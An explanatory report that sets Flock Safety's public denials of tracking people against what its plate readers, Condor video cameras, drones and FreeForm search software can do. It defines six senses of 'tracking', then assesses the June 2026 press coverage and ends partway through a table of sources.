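# Does Flock Safety track people? Its denials compared with what its cameras and search tools do

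## Flock Safety's cameras and what "tracking a person" can mean

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that makes roadside cameras, drones and search software for police departments, businesses and neighborhoods across the United States. Its best-known product is the license plate reader, a camera on a pole that photographs passing vehicles so software can read their plates and log the time and place. Flock has long said it does not track people. *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, an article on the technology news site BGR, cast doubt on this claim because Flock's products also record pedestrians and let customers search for someone by shirt and hat.

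Much of the disagreement is about what "track" means. The word can refer to at least six things a camera system might do, and Flock sells several kinds of equipment that differ in which of these they do.

### The company and its size

Three Georgia Tech alumni, Garrett Langley, Paige Todd and Matt Feury, founded Flock in 2017, according to *What to know about Flock Safety* (Silva, 2026). Langley, now the chief executive, lived in an Atlanta neighborhood that had a run of car break-ins. His account of the founding in *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* (Langley, 2026) centers on a police major's remark that most crime involves a vehicle and that police rarely have the plate number. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that the first camera was an Android phone in a rainproof box.

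Homeowners associations were Flock's first customers. Four years in, they still made up more than 40% of its business, according to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026), but police contracts later overtook them. Flock also sells to schools, prisons, hospitals, shops, apartment complexes and churches, and to federal customers including national parks, Veterans Affairs hospitals and military bases.

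Investors valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April 2026, according to Primack (2026), *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*. Gioino reports $8.3 billion, the figure the company gave Fortune that month. Gioino also cites a San Francisco Standard count of 82 contracts that ended between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months of that period. Langley responded in August that Flock was adding customers at ten times the rate it was losing them. On December 2 the company cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) describes its growth before the cuts as slower than expected.

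Flock told reporters in August 2026 that it has more than 120,000 cameras, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) and the Post. The Post describes these as cameras that scan roads, so the figure probably excludes most of the video cameras. The cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month, or roughly 5,500 per camera per day. Volunteers at DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras and maps them, had logged 133,607 plate readers of all brands by late August, about 110,000 of them Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). That count is broadly consistent with Flock's figure, since the map depends on people sending in sightings and likely misses some cameras.

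The counts of communities with Flock cameras conflict less than they seem to. Gioino reports "more than 5,000 communities across 49 states" where the cameras log passing vehicles. The Post, using Flock's own figure, reports more than 6,000 communities whose roads the cameras scan. Both can be true, and the lower figure may be older. BGR's "more than 12,000 communities" is the outlier, and BGR gives no source for it. It may come from a company profile on the Governors Highway Safety Association's website. GHSA's *Flock Safety* lists 6,000 communities, 5,000 law enforcement agencies and 1,000 businesses, which add up to 12,000. If so, BGR's figure counts many towns twice, once as a community and again as a police department. That origin is a guess, but 6,000 is the safer figure for the number of places.

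Police agencies are a separate count again. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* puts them at 7,000, out of more than 17,000 in the country.

### What Flock sells

Flock became known for its plate readers, though it confirmed to Gioino that more than half of its new revenue now comes from other products. Each reader runs on a solar panel and a cellular connection, so installers can put one almost anywhere. It takes still pictures, and software reads the plate and notes the vehicle's make, color and distinguishing features, such as a roof rack or a dented door. Officers can therefore search for a car without knowing its plate. They can also put a plate on a "hot list" and get an alert when any camera available to them photographs it.

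The Condor, by contrast, is a video camera that can pan, tilt and zoom. Customers put it in parking lots, parks and intersections to watch people as well as vehicles. For *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, a 404 Media reporter stood under a Condor in Bakersfield, California, and watched its live video on a phone, because Flock had left at least 60 Condors streaming with no password. *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage from that investigation in which 404 Media describes the Condor as a model for recording and tracking people, and reports seeing one zoom in on a woman walking her dog. Flock's product page, *Video Cameras*, advertises alerts for people and vehicles, and a Guardian Mode in which a Condor turns and zooms by itself to keep a detected person or vehicle in view. Flock also offers fixed video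 cameras.

Flock's drones launch when a 911 call comes in or a plate reader gets a match. They can follow a person or a car at up to 60 miles an hour, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. The company calls drones its fastest-growing line. It also sells Raven, a microphone system that detects gunshots and other sounds, and camera trailers that customers can tow to a site.

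Flock's software connects all this. FreeForm finds images that match a description typed in ordinary language. FlockOS puts plate readers, video and audio on one dashboard, and Flock911 adds the audio and location of emergency calls. Nova connects camera data with police case files, jail records and public records, which are the records that contain people's names.

Langley gives an example of Flock's tools working together. After a robbery at a Levi's store in a Colorado suburb, police had no plate number or name to begin with, but they had a description of a white van with blue and black paint that made it look like a cow. Someone entered that description as a FreeForm alert to every Flock camera within a few miles, and a drone went up. Minutes later a camera matched the van at a strip mall, and police made the arrest 21 minutes after the 911 call.

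### Who owns the cameras and who can search them

Customers lease the cameras for around $3,000 each per year, according to the Post's reading of public contracts, and Flock takes the hardware back when a contract ends. But customers own the footage under Flock Safety's *Terms and Conditions* (2025), including footage from any of their own cameras that they connect to the system. Flock gets a license to use the data to run the service and a permanent right to remove identifying details and train its software on what remains.

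Stanley's (2025) article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*, reports that Flock's default police agreement lets the company disclose a department's data "for investigative purposes" even if the department has limited access to its own officers. Boston's police had this clause changed. Flock says it never shares data on its own. That could be true despite the clause, because the clause permits disclosure without requiring it, and Stanley gives no instance of Flock using it.

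Gioino reports that the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general found a contract reserving use "for any purpose in Flock's sole discretion." That phrase alone doesn't establish that Flock can use footage however it likes. In the 2025 standard terms, the same words refer to Flock's own software and intellectual property, which the definitions separate from footage. The Los Angeles contract may be worded differently.

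Each police agency decides which of its officers get a login. Flock told the Post that it has 140,000 active users. Officers don't need a warrant to search. They enter a plate and a reason, and the system returns the plate's sightings. An audit log records who searched, when, on which cameras and why. In August 2026 Flock announced that police would also have to enter a case code before searching, except in emergencies, and that customers could limit outside agencies' searches of their data to certain types of offense.

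Agencies can share their cameras with one another, which turns thousands of local contracts into something like a national system. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) describes the options. A department can share with one other department, with every agency inside a chosen radius, or with its whole state. It can also join National Lookup, which lets officers search the cameras of every other member, but only by complete plate number, not by a description of a car or person. Flock has turned off National Lookup in states, such as California, that forbid sharing across state lines. Homeowners associations and businesses can give police access to their cameras but can't access police data. Federal agencies can have only one-to-one sharing arrangements, and only if the local customer allows it.

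Most departments have chosen to share widely. According to Stanley, Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that 75% of its police customers had joined National Lookup. Stanley also reports that Massachusetts departments had opened drivers' data to 7,000 agencies and organizations nationwide. Departments can also share live video. In a Flock training video that the ACLU of Massachusetts obtained, the permissions one agency can grant another include access to its video system.

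Flock describes all of this as the customer's choice, and customers do control the setting. It is less clear how deliberately they have chosen. Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told Security Management that broad sharing is the default on "some platforms," without saying which. He also pointed to a police chief who had not known that the department had opted into nationwide lookup.

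### Six things people call tracking

BGR quotes a testimonial on Flock's website in which a police major says officers watched vehicles pass the plate readers and "tracked them across the city." Tracking here means a series of sightings at fixed points. 404 Media calls the Condor a people-tracking camera because its lens turns to keep one walker in the frame. People who are afraid of being tracked usually fear that somebody knows who they are and where they go.

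Suppose a woman walks past a camera on Main Street at 8:10 on a Tuesday morning. Here is what the system might do.

1. Capture an image. The camera records a picture with her in it. She might be in the background of a photograph of a passing car, and it may be that nobody ever looks at it.
2. Detection. Software marks that the picture contains a person, and where. The output might be a box around her and a confidence score of 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how sure the software is. It contains nothing about who she is.
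3. Indexing. The system stores her picture with labels, or with a numerical summary of what it shows, so that a search can find it. On Friday an officer types "woman in a green coat" and her picture comes up.
4. Following. The camera or the software keeps her in view from one video frame to the next as she crosses the street. Computer vision researchers call this tracking. With a single camera, it ends when she turns the corner.
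5. Building a movement record. Someone, or some program, joins sightings of her from different cameras into a list: Main Street at 8:10, the pharmacy at 8:25, a clinic at 8:50.
6. Identification. Someone attaches a name to her, through facial recognition, through the registration of the car she gets into, or because the officer at the screen went to school with her.

Some of these can happen without the others, including those listed before them. An old shop camera that records to tape captures her and does nothing else. An alert that someone is in a closed parking garage needs detection, but it would still work if the system deleted the picture a minute later. A guard moving a camera with a joystick can follow her across a plaza without any software and without knowing her name.

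For Flock, the most important distinction is between following a car and recording its movements. A plate reader photographs a car at a fixed point, and the car is then out of sight until it reaches another camera, but enough pictures of the same plate show where the car has been. After the shooting at Brown University in December 2025, Gioino writes, Providence police had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates but did not have a name. They searched the records of more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. The search gave them the plate number, which led them to a rental company. Police therefore had a record of the car's movements before they knew who was driving it.

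A search can also start with a known person. The Post describes a Georgia police chief, Michael Steffman, who looked up the plates of a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. Steffman already knew whose cars they were, so he didn't need Flock's system to identify anyone.

A pedestrian has no plate, so to make the same kind of list for the woman on Main Street, software would have to match her from camera to camera by her face, clothes or build, or an officer would have to look through search results and match her by eye. That makes it harder to build a movement record for someone on foot than for a car, and how much harder depends on what the search tools can do.

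A denial can therefore be correct about one of the six meanings of tracking without addressing another. Langley writes of the plate readers, "They're not following you." That is correct, but a record of someone's movements doesn't require following them. Flock's description of Guardian Mode in Flock Safety's *New AI Video Analytics Features* (2024) includes the label "Follow Movements Automatically" and, two sentences later, the words "not continuous tracking." Whether both can be true depends on which meaning each phrase has. The remaining questions are which of the six each Flock product does and which of them the company denies.

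## What Flock has said about recording and tracking people

Flock's denials date from different years and cover different equipment. Most are about the license plate readers, but Flock often words them as if they applied to the whole company or to every camera it sells. This broad wording made little difference when plate readers were its main product, but matters more now that Flock also sells video cameras and a tool for finding people in stored images.

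### The promise never to record pedestrians

Flock Safety promises on the Bloomington, Illinois, police department's web page that it "does not and will never include facial recognition or footage of passerby or pedestrians." The company wrote the text, which refers to "our cameras" and ends with the slogan "Let's defeat crime together" and Flock's web address. The same passage appears in a question-and-answer sheet that Flock prepared for the media.

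In the undated media sheet, Flock gives its size as 1,200 cities and just over 270 employees. It has since grown to several times that size, so the sheet is probably several years old. The only camera the sheet describes is the Falcon, a plate reader, so Flock probably had plate readers in mind when it made the promise. But the promise refers to "Flock Safety" as a whole, and the word "never" has no time limit.

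Flock has not kept the promise as worded. By 2024 it was advertising Guardian Mode for the Condor, which keeps a walking person in view and therefore records pedestrians. Flock has come closer to keeping the part of the promise about facial recognition. It still says it doesn't use facial recognition, and the people searches it advertises work from clothing and other visible details.

It is harder to say whether the promise holds for the plate readers alone, because that depends on what else appears in their pictures of passing cars. Flock words this point more carefully. The Bloomington text describes the cameras as "not designed to capture faces or images of the driver/passengers." That is a statement about their purpose, and a camera aimed at license plates can still photograph someone on the sidewalk. An April 2024 version of Flock's plate reader policy lists the data the system holds: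 the plate number, an image of the vehicle, the vehicle's characteristics, and the date, time and location. The list doesn't mention people, but a photograph of a car with a woman walking behind it would still count as an image of a vehicle, so the list doesn't rule out people in the pictures.

Flock also says in the media sheet that its cameras "cannot follow or track vehicles once they leave the camera's view," which is plainly true of a fixed camera on a pole. Its denial that it marks "specific locations of where people have been" is much harder to defend, because every plate record includes a time and a place. That denial is true only if the location of a person's car never counts as the location of the person.

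Flock argues in the same sheet that plate data isn't personally identifiable information because the readers collect nothing about who is driving. *The Growing Surveillance Network in the USA*, which reproduces an article from the surveillance trade publication IPVM, rejects this. The law ties each plate to a registered owner, so IPVM considers every read a record about a particular person as well. IPVM has the stronger argument about owners. Flock is right that the owner may not be driving, but police routinely start with the owner.

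Flock also promises in the sheet that it "will never record names, phone numbers, or addresses." A plate reader cannot photograph a driver's name, but the police records that Nova links to camera data do contain names. Flock could argue that the police recorded the names and Nova only retrieves them. Even so, residents can no longer learn much from the promise about what an officer will see on the screen.

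Old promises like this can stay in use after the products they described have changed. Flock can update its own website, but a police department that copied the company's text has to notice that it is out of date. A Bloomington resident who reads the page has no obvious way to learn that Flock wrote the text about a plate reader, or that the company later began advertising cameras for watching people.

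### "Cannot track people or vehicles over time"

In its more recent denials, Flock Safety explicitly mentions plate readers. An undated Flock handout in a meeting packet from Whitewater, Wisconsin, lists as a myth the claim that plate readers "can track people everywhere they go." Flock answers that they "do not continuously track vehicles." This is accurate but doesn't fully address the claim, because a record of movements doesn't require continuous tracking.

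Flock Safety makes its strongest denial in *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026), a blog post that carries dates in both February and March. The company says its plate readers "cannot track people or vehicles over time" and "do not and cannot track vehicles, much less individual people," because a reader takes a "point-in-time image" of the rear of a vehicle. It adds that the readers are "incapable of tracking the whole of anyone's movements" and says courts have consistently agreed.

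Flock is right that the readers can't capture the whole of anyone's movements, because they cover only the roads where customers have installed them. The post says each camera covers a corridor of 40 to 70 feet. But Flock's summary at the top of the post leaves out "the whole of" and makes the stronger claim that the readers cannot track over time at all. That's roughly correct for a single camera but wrong for the database, at least if a list of dated sightings counts as tracking. Flock keeps plate images for 30 days by default, according to the media sheet, and Providence police used such records to trace the gray Nissan after the Brown University shooting.

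Flock also cites an analysis that divides time into 30-minute windows and finds that no camera captured a given vehicle in the overwhelming majority of them. This shows that the record has gaps, but it can still be informative. A car that passes one camera at 7:40 every morning and another at 5:50 every evening is missing from 46 of the day's 48 windows, or about 96%. Those two sightings would still give a good idea of when the driver leaves for work and comes home.

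Later in the same post, Flock uses "track" in the broader sense when it defends sharing between police departments. It describes a tool that officers can use across jurisdictions "to track a stolen vehicle or locate a kidnapping suspect." Flock argues that being able to carry out targeted investigations isn't the same as intending to watch everybody. That distinction is reasonable, but in making it Flock concedes the capability it denies at the start of the post.

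The post also discusses a disputed search in Johnson County, Texas, for which an officer entered the reason "had an abortion, search for female." BGR, relying on the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that deputies used a missing-person case as a pretext to track a woman they suspected of having an abortion. Flock cites the sheriff's account that she was believed to be in danger from domestic violence and that officers wanted to check on her safety. The accounts differ on why deputies were looking for her, but in both, police were using plate readers to look for a person.

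Flock presents its ability to help find suspects as a selling point to police. IPVM quotes a Flock FAQ in which the company tells officers that detectives with plate readers "can pinpoint the suspect's last known location." It also quotes a Flock blog for law enforcement on how agencies can "monitor the vehicle movements of suspected offenders." Flock is careful to write "vehicle movements" there, but detectives want the vehicle's location because they expect it to lead them to the person they suspect.

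BGR compared the phrase "track people or vehicles over time" with Flock's advertising for searches by clothing, and suggested that the two were hard to reconcile. The comparison is not quite fair, because Flock made the claim about its plate readers and says the people searches work on its other cameras. BGR would have had a better case if it had compared the claim with the purpose of the plate readers.

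### How Flock advertises finding people

According to BGR, Flock has increasingly marketed "people detection" to police and private customers. It also advertises searching for a particular person by appearance, and BGR quotes the examples "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and "woman with red handbag." BGR reports that Flock presents such searches to agencies as a way to "turn partial details into leads" on suspects and missing people. Such a search requires indexing but not identification, though police looking for a missing woman may already know her name.

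BGR also quotes Flock's assurance that its "ALPR system does not recognize faces or identify people." This doesn't contradict the advertising, because the assurance is about plate readers and identification, and the advertising is for finding people by their clothes. A reader could easily conclude from the assurance that Flock's products have nothing to do with people, but Flock doesn't say that in the quoted sentence.

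Flock has changed its advertising after criticism at least once. An advertisement for Raven, its microphone system, showed an alert for "screaming," which suggested that the device listens for human voices. BGR reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation drew attention to this and that Flock has since changed the word to "distress." The new word is vaguer and could still cover a scream. Flock denies that Raven is an eavesdropping tool. It says the device reacts only to certain sounds and that its gunshot detectors hold no more than 50 seconds of audio at a time.

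### "Not designed to search for people"

Flock's website also has a much broader denial than the ones about plate readers. Jalopnik's *How Do Flock Cameras Work?* quotes the company as saying its cameras are not "designed to search for people, scan faces, or track individuals." The article puts the number of Flock cameras at more than 80,000, well below the 120,000 that Flock reported in August 2026, so the wording had probably been online for some time by then. It was still there on September 24, when Crimmins (2026) quoted it in *How do you solve a problem like Flock?* for the technology news site Tech Brew, with "Flock cameras" as the subject.

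Jalopnik calls Flock's statement a distinction without a difference, because police can monitor a car by its plate and the owner will often be in it. That objection applies to Flock's denial that it tracks individuals, but less to its denial that it scans faces, because scanning faces would be a separate and more intrusive capability.

Jalopnik also suspects that Flock collects biometric information after all, because the company says it keeps "CJIS data" (criminal justice information), which can include biometrics, in a special government cloud. This evidence is weak because Flock's cameras check plates against an FBI list of stolen and wanted vehicles, which alone would probably explain why the company needs storage approved for such data.

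The bigger problem is "search for people." Taken literally, the sentence is only about what Flock designed its cameras to do. It leaves out the software, which does the searching, and what customers can do with the cameras. But Flock advertises a search tool with a man in a cowboy hat as its example, so it clearly did design part of its system to search for people. The sentence may be a fair description of the plate readers, but it's misleading as a description of everything Flock sells.

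### The letter to Senator Hawley

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation of Flock on August 26, 2026. In a letter his office published in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), he asked Langley for documents by September 8. His main complaint was about a national database of drivers' vehicle scans, and he noted that the Supreme Court treats a comprehensive record of a person's past movements differently from ordinary observation in public.

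Senator Josh Hawley then invited Langley and the heads of three competitors (Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada) to a hearing on September 23. All four declined to testify, Roll Call reported in *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Langley answered by letter instead. According to the *Press Releases* page of Hawley's office, Flock agreed in the letter that Congress should create a federal framework for the technology.

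Hawley read from the letter at the hearing. Crimmins quotes Langley as writing that it is "possible to search for humans in images taken by Flock cameras." She also reports that, according to the letter, Flock does little to oversee how customers use the images and lets them store photos and videos as they see fit. This is looser than Flock's promise in its old media sheet to delete all footage after 30 days unless an elected body or official set a different period.

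After the hearing, Flock qualified the admission, telling Crimmins that customers can search for people only in images from its "non-license plate reader cameras." It said searches must use something visible, such as shirt color or glasses, and cannot use "a biometric template," a set of face or body measurements that software compares to recognize the same person again. Flock also said it blocks searches for race, skin tone or ethnicity. Paris Lewbel, its public relations manager, added that the company had demonstrated the search to Hawley's staff and explained which cameras it works on.

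The sentence that Crimmins quotes from the letter refers to "Flock cameras" without exception and doesn't mention the limit to other cameras. Langley may have stated that limit elsewhere in the letter. If he didn't, Flock gave a senator a broader answer than it meant to and corrected it the next day. Either way, Flock's settled position is that people searches work on its video products but not on its plate readers.

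Hawley's spoken account went further than the words he quoted. In *Flock cameras can reportedly search for people, not just license plates*, a post on the Investment Watch Blog, Mark (2026) reports that Hawley said customers could search "based on people's images" and mentioned pictures of the inside of cars. That phrase suggests uploading a photograph of someone's face and getting back matches, which is facial recognition. Flock conceded something different, that customers could search for images that contain people. Mark goes further than Hawley, claiming that Flock admitted to saving images of every American inside their vehicles. The quoted part of the letter doesn't support that, and Flock's account of plate readers that photograph the rear of vehicles suggests otherwise. The blog is also a poor source for such a large claim.

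Crimmins seems wrong to describe the letter as the first time Flock itself had admitted to this capability. Flock had been advertising people detection and searches by clothing at least since June, when BGR quoted its marketing, and it had announced Guardian Mode two years earlier. In the letter, Flock plainly described the capability to a Senate committee while its website still said the cameras weren't designed for it. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the hearing that Flock "seems to change its story from week to week," but a better explanation for most of the inconsistency is that Flock has told customers and critics different things at the same time.

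### Which kind of tracking each statement denies

The table lists Flock's denials roughly by date, with the undated handout next to the newer plate reader statements it resembles. It also classifies the denials by the six meanings of tracking: capture, detection, indexing, following, a movement record and identification.

| Flock's words | Date | Equipment covered | What they deny |
|---|---|---|---|
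| "will never include facial recognition or footage of passerby or pedestrians" | Undated, early | Whole company as worded; probably meant plate readers | Capture, and identification by face |
| "cannot follow or track vehicles once they leave the camera's view" | Undated, early | Plate readers | Following |
| "doesn't mark specific locations of where people have been" | Undated, early | Whole company as worded | Movement record |
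| "will never record names, phone numbers, or addresses" | Undated, early | Whole company as worded | Identification |
| "not continuous tracking" | 2024 | Guardian Mode on the Condor | Following, at least without a break |
| "do not continuously track vehicles" | Undated | Plate readers | Following |
| "cannot track people or vehicles over time" | Early 2026 | Plate readers | Movement record |
| "incapable of tracking the whole of anyone's movements" | Early 2026 | Plate readers | A complete movement record |
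| "They're not following you" | 2026 | Plate readers | Following |
| "does not recognize faces or identify people" | Quoted June 2026 | Plate readers | Identification |
| "not designed to search for people, scan faces, or track individuals" | Online September 2026 | "Flock cameras" | Indexing, identification, and following or a movement record, but only as a purpose |
| "not a biometric template" | September 2026 | Cameras other than plate readers | Searching by face or body measurements |

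Flock has been most consistent in denying that it uses facial recognition, both in its plate readers and in its cameras generally. Those denials don't rule out other ways to get a person's name, such as looking up a plate's registration. Flock's denials that it follows people are accurate for plate readers, which can't move, but they don't address the worry about a stored list of places someone has been.

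Flock's most emphatic denials about movement records concern its plate readers, the products best suited to making such records. It has said much less about people on foot. An old statement says Flock "doesn't mark" where people have been, and another says its cameras are not "designed to" track individuals. Even if both are true, an officer could still search several video cameras for the same red handbag and write down the times.

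## What the June 2026 reports claimed and what they rested on

In June 2026, three reports covered the discrepancy between Flock's denials and what its products do. Atlanta News First and InvestigateTV, a national investigative program, released a television investigation by Brendan Keefe on June 15. BGR published a feature the same evening, and ZeroHedge, a financial and political news site, followed on June 16. Only Keefe had done much original reporting. BGR relied largely on Flock's marketing, and ZeroHedge mostly retold Keefe's story under a stronger headline.

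### The television investigation

Keefe, in *Flock Safety claims cameras don't track people*, compared the company's denial with its own training webinars, a demonstration of a Condor on a trail in Georgia, and an interview with Josh Thomas, Flock's chief communications officer. On the company web page that carries Langley's title, Flock answers a question about facial recognition by saying "Flock cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals." The rest of the answer is about searching for vehicles, but that sentence isn't limited to vehicle searches, so Keefe could reasonably apply it to everything Flock sells.

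The webinars are his best evidence, because in them Flock is teaching police how to use the system rather than answering critics. In one, an instructor gives "the example of tracking that vehicle from location to location to location." This contradicts Flock's statement earlier in 2026 that its plate readers "do not and cannot track vehicles," though it isn't evidence about pedestrians. The instructor used "tracking" to mean a series of sightings at different cameras. Flock could reply that this was a loose use of the word, but critics usually mean the same thing by it.

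KWQC, an Iowa station, dropped the word "vehicle" in its own summary of the story and applied the instructor's phrase to suspects instead. KWQC may have been summarizing several clips, but its version makes a line about a car sound like a line about a person. Dwyer's (2026) blog account of the broadcast, *Flock Safety's Claim That It Doesn't Track People Faces Mounting Questions*, kept the reference to vehicles.

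Another webinar includes the line "you're able to track your suspect's movements." This line is about tracking a person, but it doesn't name a product. It probably refers to plate readers, since Flock elsewhere advertises them to police as a way to monitor the "vehicle movements of suspected offenders." It could also refer to a Condor, and the published accounts of the webinar don't give enough context to tell which.

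In a third video, a police officer describes using Flock cameras to "track him all the way over to another state," in this case Kentucky. The suspect almost certainly crossed the state line in a vehicle, but the officer said "him," evidently seeing no need to distinguish the car from its driver. The wording is a customer's, but Flock chose to use it to train other customers.

Only one of the quoted phrases is about someone on foot. According to Dwyer, training videos describe Guardian Mode as able to "acquire and track" people as they walk. That is direct evidence that Flock uses "track" for following a pedestrian, and it concerns the Condor rather than the plate readers. But Dwyer quotes just three words, and the description of whom the camera tracks is Dwyer's own. The demonstration is better evidence of what the Condor does. Guessing Headlights' *Investigators Say Flock's Own Training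 Videos Contradicts Its Claim* reports that a reporter walked the trail and the camera kept following him when he changed direction.

Keefe also relied on Benn Jordan, the security researcher who had found the unprotected Condor video streams. Jordan told him that Flock's cameras "quite literally use AI to zoom in and follow you around," whether or not police have any interest in you. That is about right for a Condor in Guardian Mode, but a plate reader can't zoom in or follow anyone.

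The subheading on Keefe's article calls the device that follows pedestrians Flock's "newest." If he meant the Condor, that's doubtful, because Flock had announced Guardian Mode for the Condor two years earlier. Jordan suggested that the Condor appeared soon after Flock was stressing that its cameras photographed only plates. The Condor did come after Flock's old promise never to record pedestrians, but Flock issued its 2026 denials long after it had begun selling the Condor.

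### The interview with Josh Thomas

Thomas has worked at Flock since 2018 and had already defended the company on video. In an April article reproduced in *The Growing Surveillance Network in the USA*, IPVM quotes him calling it a "common misconception that Flock tracks you wherever you go." He said that a plate reader records one moment at one place, and that "the only information that's there is the back of the car." He gave Keefe much the same argument about moments in time.

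That argument doesn't work for Guardian Mode, because a Condor shoots video and often films people. Accounts of the interview differ on what Thomas said when Keefe raised this. *Utterly Flocked* (Durden, 2026), on ZeroHedge, reports that Thomas attributed the feature to object detection and denied that it was persistent tracking. Guessing Headlights reports that Flock argued the feature doesn't track a person's movements "in the broader sense." Dwyer reports only that company representatives insisted the cameras weren't tracking people. None of the three quotes the reply directly.

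How good the answer was depends on which version is right. Guardian Mode relies on detection, but a camera that then turns to keep the person in view is also following them, so "object detection" would only partly describe the feature. The reply in Guessing Headlights is easier to defend. If "the broader sense" means a record of where someone goes after leaving the camera's view, one Condor following one walker doesn't produce that.

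Thomas also told Keefe that Flock helps solve about 700,000 crimes a year. Durden and Dwyer both repeat the number as the company's claim, but neither explains how Flock determines that it helped solve a crime. Thomas blamed the exposed video streams on Verizon, which he said had supplied the wrong SIM cards. Verizon didn't respond to requests for comment.

The description of Atlanta News First's follow-up podcast, *Flock cameras track everyone for 30 days. Who's watching the watchers?* (2026), is more careful about the products than the title suggests. It calls the plate reader system a database of "vehicle movement" and separately mentions "person-tracking systems" as something Flock is expanding into. "Everyone" in the title therefore means everyone whose car passes a plate reader.

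### BGR's account of pedestrians in the pictures

Alec Hively's feature for BGR, which the site labels an evergreen "Mini-Feature," is a guide to Flock's products and the objections to them. It doesn't mention the television investigation. Its most important claim about tracking is that "Flock's cameras and ALPRs also capture drivers and pedestrians." If that's right, Flock's plate readers photograph people as well as cars, and the old promise is untrue even for the product it was probably written about.

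BGR gives no source for the sentence and no example of such a picture, though better evidence was available. *Creepy Reality Behind the License Plate Cameras in Your Town* (2026) quotes an interview in which Jordan said the company's plate readers "do store pictures of people," and that he knew this because he had found pictures of himself. His first-hand account is not conclusive, because he had also had access to Condor video and said he found the pictures in "the footage," so the plate readers may not have taken them.

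BGR has stronger evidence for its claim that FreeForm returns both vehicle and pedestrian matches. Its examples of searches by clothing come from Flock's marketing. That marketing is about the best source for whether Flock offers something it tells the public it doesn't do, even though companies have reason to exaggerate in their advertising. It is much less useful for finding out how accurate the searches are or which cameras they cover.

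BGR seems to be wrong when it says FreeForm lets customers look for pedestrians across Flock's "national network." National Lookup, as Flock described it in 2025, doesn't accept descriptions of people. A police department could still search many other agencies' cameras by description if those agencies had shared them in some other way, and such a search could cover a large area, though not the whole country.

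Some of BGR's background figures also look unreliable. Besides the doubtful count of 12,000 communities, it gives Flock's value as $7.5 billion, about two months after investors valued the company at more than $8 billion. Neither figure affects the argument about pedestrians, but BGR appears to have taken both from older pages without checking them.

BGR says Flock "has been more candid about the data its cameras collect than its competitors," though it doesn't compare them. It credits Flock with logging every search, requiring a reason for each one, offering filters that block prohibited searches and banning racially charged ones. But it criticizes most of these safeguards for depending on customers to police themselves. Requiring a reason deters misuse only if officers enter it honestly and someone reads the log.

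InvestigateTV's later reporting is a reason to qualify the praise for candor. According to WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands*, an August 2026 follow-up, Flock removed the officer's name, the plate and the written reason from the logs that show a department which outside agencies have searched its cameras. Flock said that activists had used released logs to expose undercover officers, that nearly 200 law enforcement leaders had complained, and that the agency making the search still keeps the full record. Those reasons are serious, but the change also blocks the method InvestigateTV had used to confirm dozens of searches of one Indiana man's plate, after his local police refused to say who was looking for him.

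BGR and InvestigateTV also disagree about how well the audits work. Citing the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, BGR says Flock's safeguards exposed only a small fraction of the officers who had misused the system. InvestigateTV catalogued more than 70 cases of alleged misuse and found that "internal audits" were credited with exposing most of them. Thomas likewise said of one case that "our tool was the one that showed that they were doing something illegal." Both findings could be true, because the two groups collected different cases and a police department's internal audit may start with a victim's complaint rather than something Flock's software detected.

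### ZeroHedge's headline

"Tyler Durden" is a pen name that ZeroHedge's writers share. The article credits Atlanta News First, the source of nearly all its quotations. It is still useful because it quotes the webinar lines more fully than KWQC does. It adds mainly framing, which contains the errors.

Durden's headline describes a "Nationwide Network Of Warrantless Pedestrian-Tracking Cameras." The text then puts the network at more than 88,000 Flock cameras, a figure from the DeFlock map. Together, the headline and the figure suggest that all of these cameras track pedestrians.

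The map doesn't support that. 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* reports that DeFlock's founder, Will Freeman, said he had changed the site's language from "You're being tracked!" to "an open source project mapping ALPRs." The map shows fixed plate readers, including some from other companies. By late August, about 82% of them were Flock's. If the share was the same in June, around 72,000 of the 88,000 readers belonged to Flock.

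Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* makes clear that the cameras that turn to follow people, called Condors, are a separate product from the plate readers. Durden doesn't estimate how many Condors there are. The article counts only the ones that Jordan found streaming openly, giving "over 70" in one sentence and Thomas's "roughly 60-70" shortly afterward. The headline has some basis, since Flock sells cameras that follow pedestrians and customers have installed them in more than one state, but it uses the number of plate readers to suggest that cameras with the Condor's abilities are spreading fast.

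Durden also says police can reconstruct "months of travel history for any vehicle with a few clicks." Later, the same article puts the search limit at 30 days, and Jordan compares the result to having a GPS tracker on your car for a month. The one-month figure is correct for Flock's default setting.

An agency could get a longer record if it keeps data for more than 30 days, as some customers may, or if it searches the same plate every month and saves the results. Bob Sklar, the Indiana man in InvestigateTV's follow-up, found 63 logged searches of his plate between December 2024 and the end of 2025, some reaching back 30 days. Officers who saved the results could have pieced together much of his year, but that would take persistence rather than a few clicks. Durden doesn't offer longer retention or repeated searches as an explanation.

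### Where each claim came from

The table lists the reports' main claims and the evidence behind them. A first-hand source is either a person who did or saw what is described, or Flock's own material.

| Claim | Who reported it | First-hand source | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police can track a vehicle "from location to location to location" | Keefe | Instructor in a Flock webinar | Plate readers |
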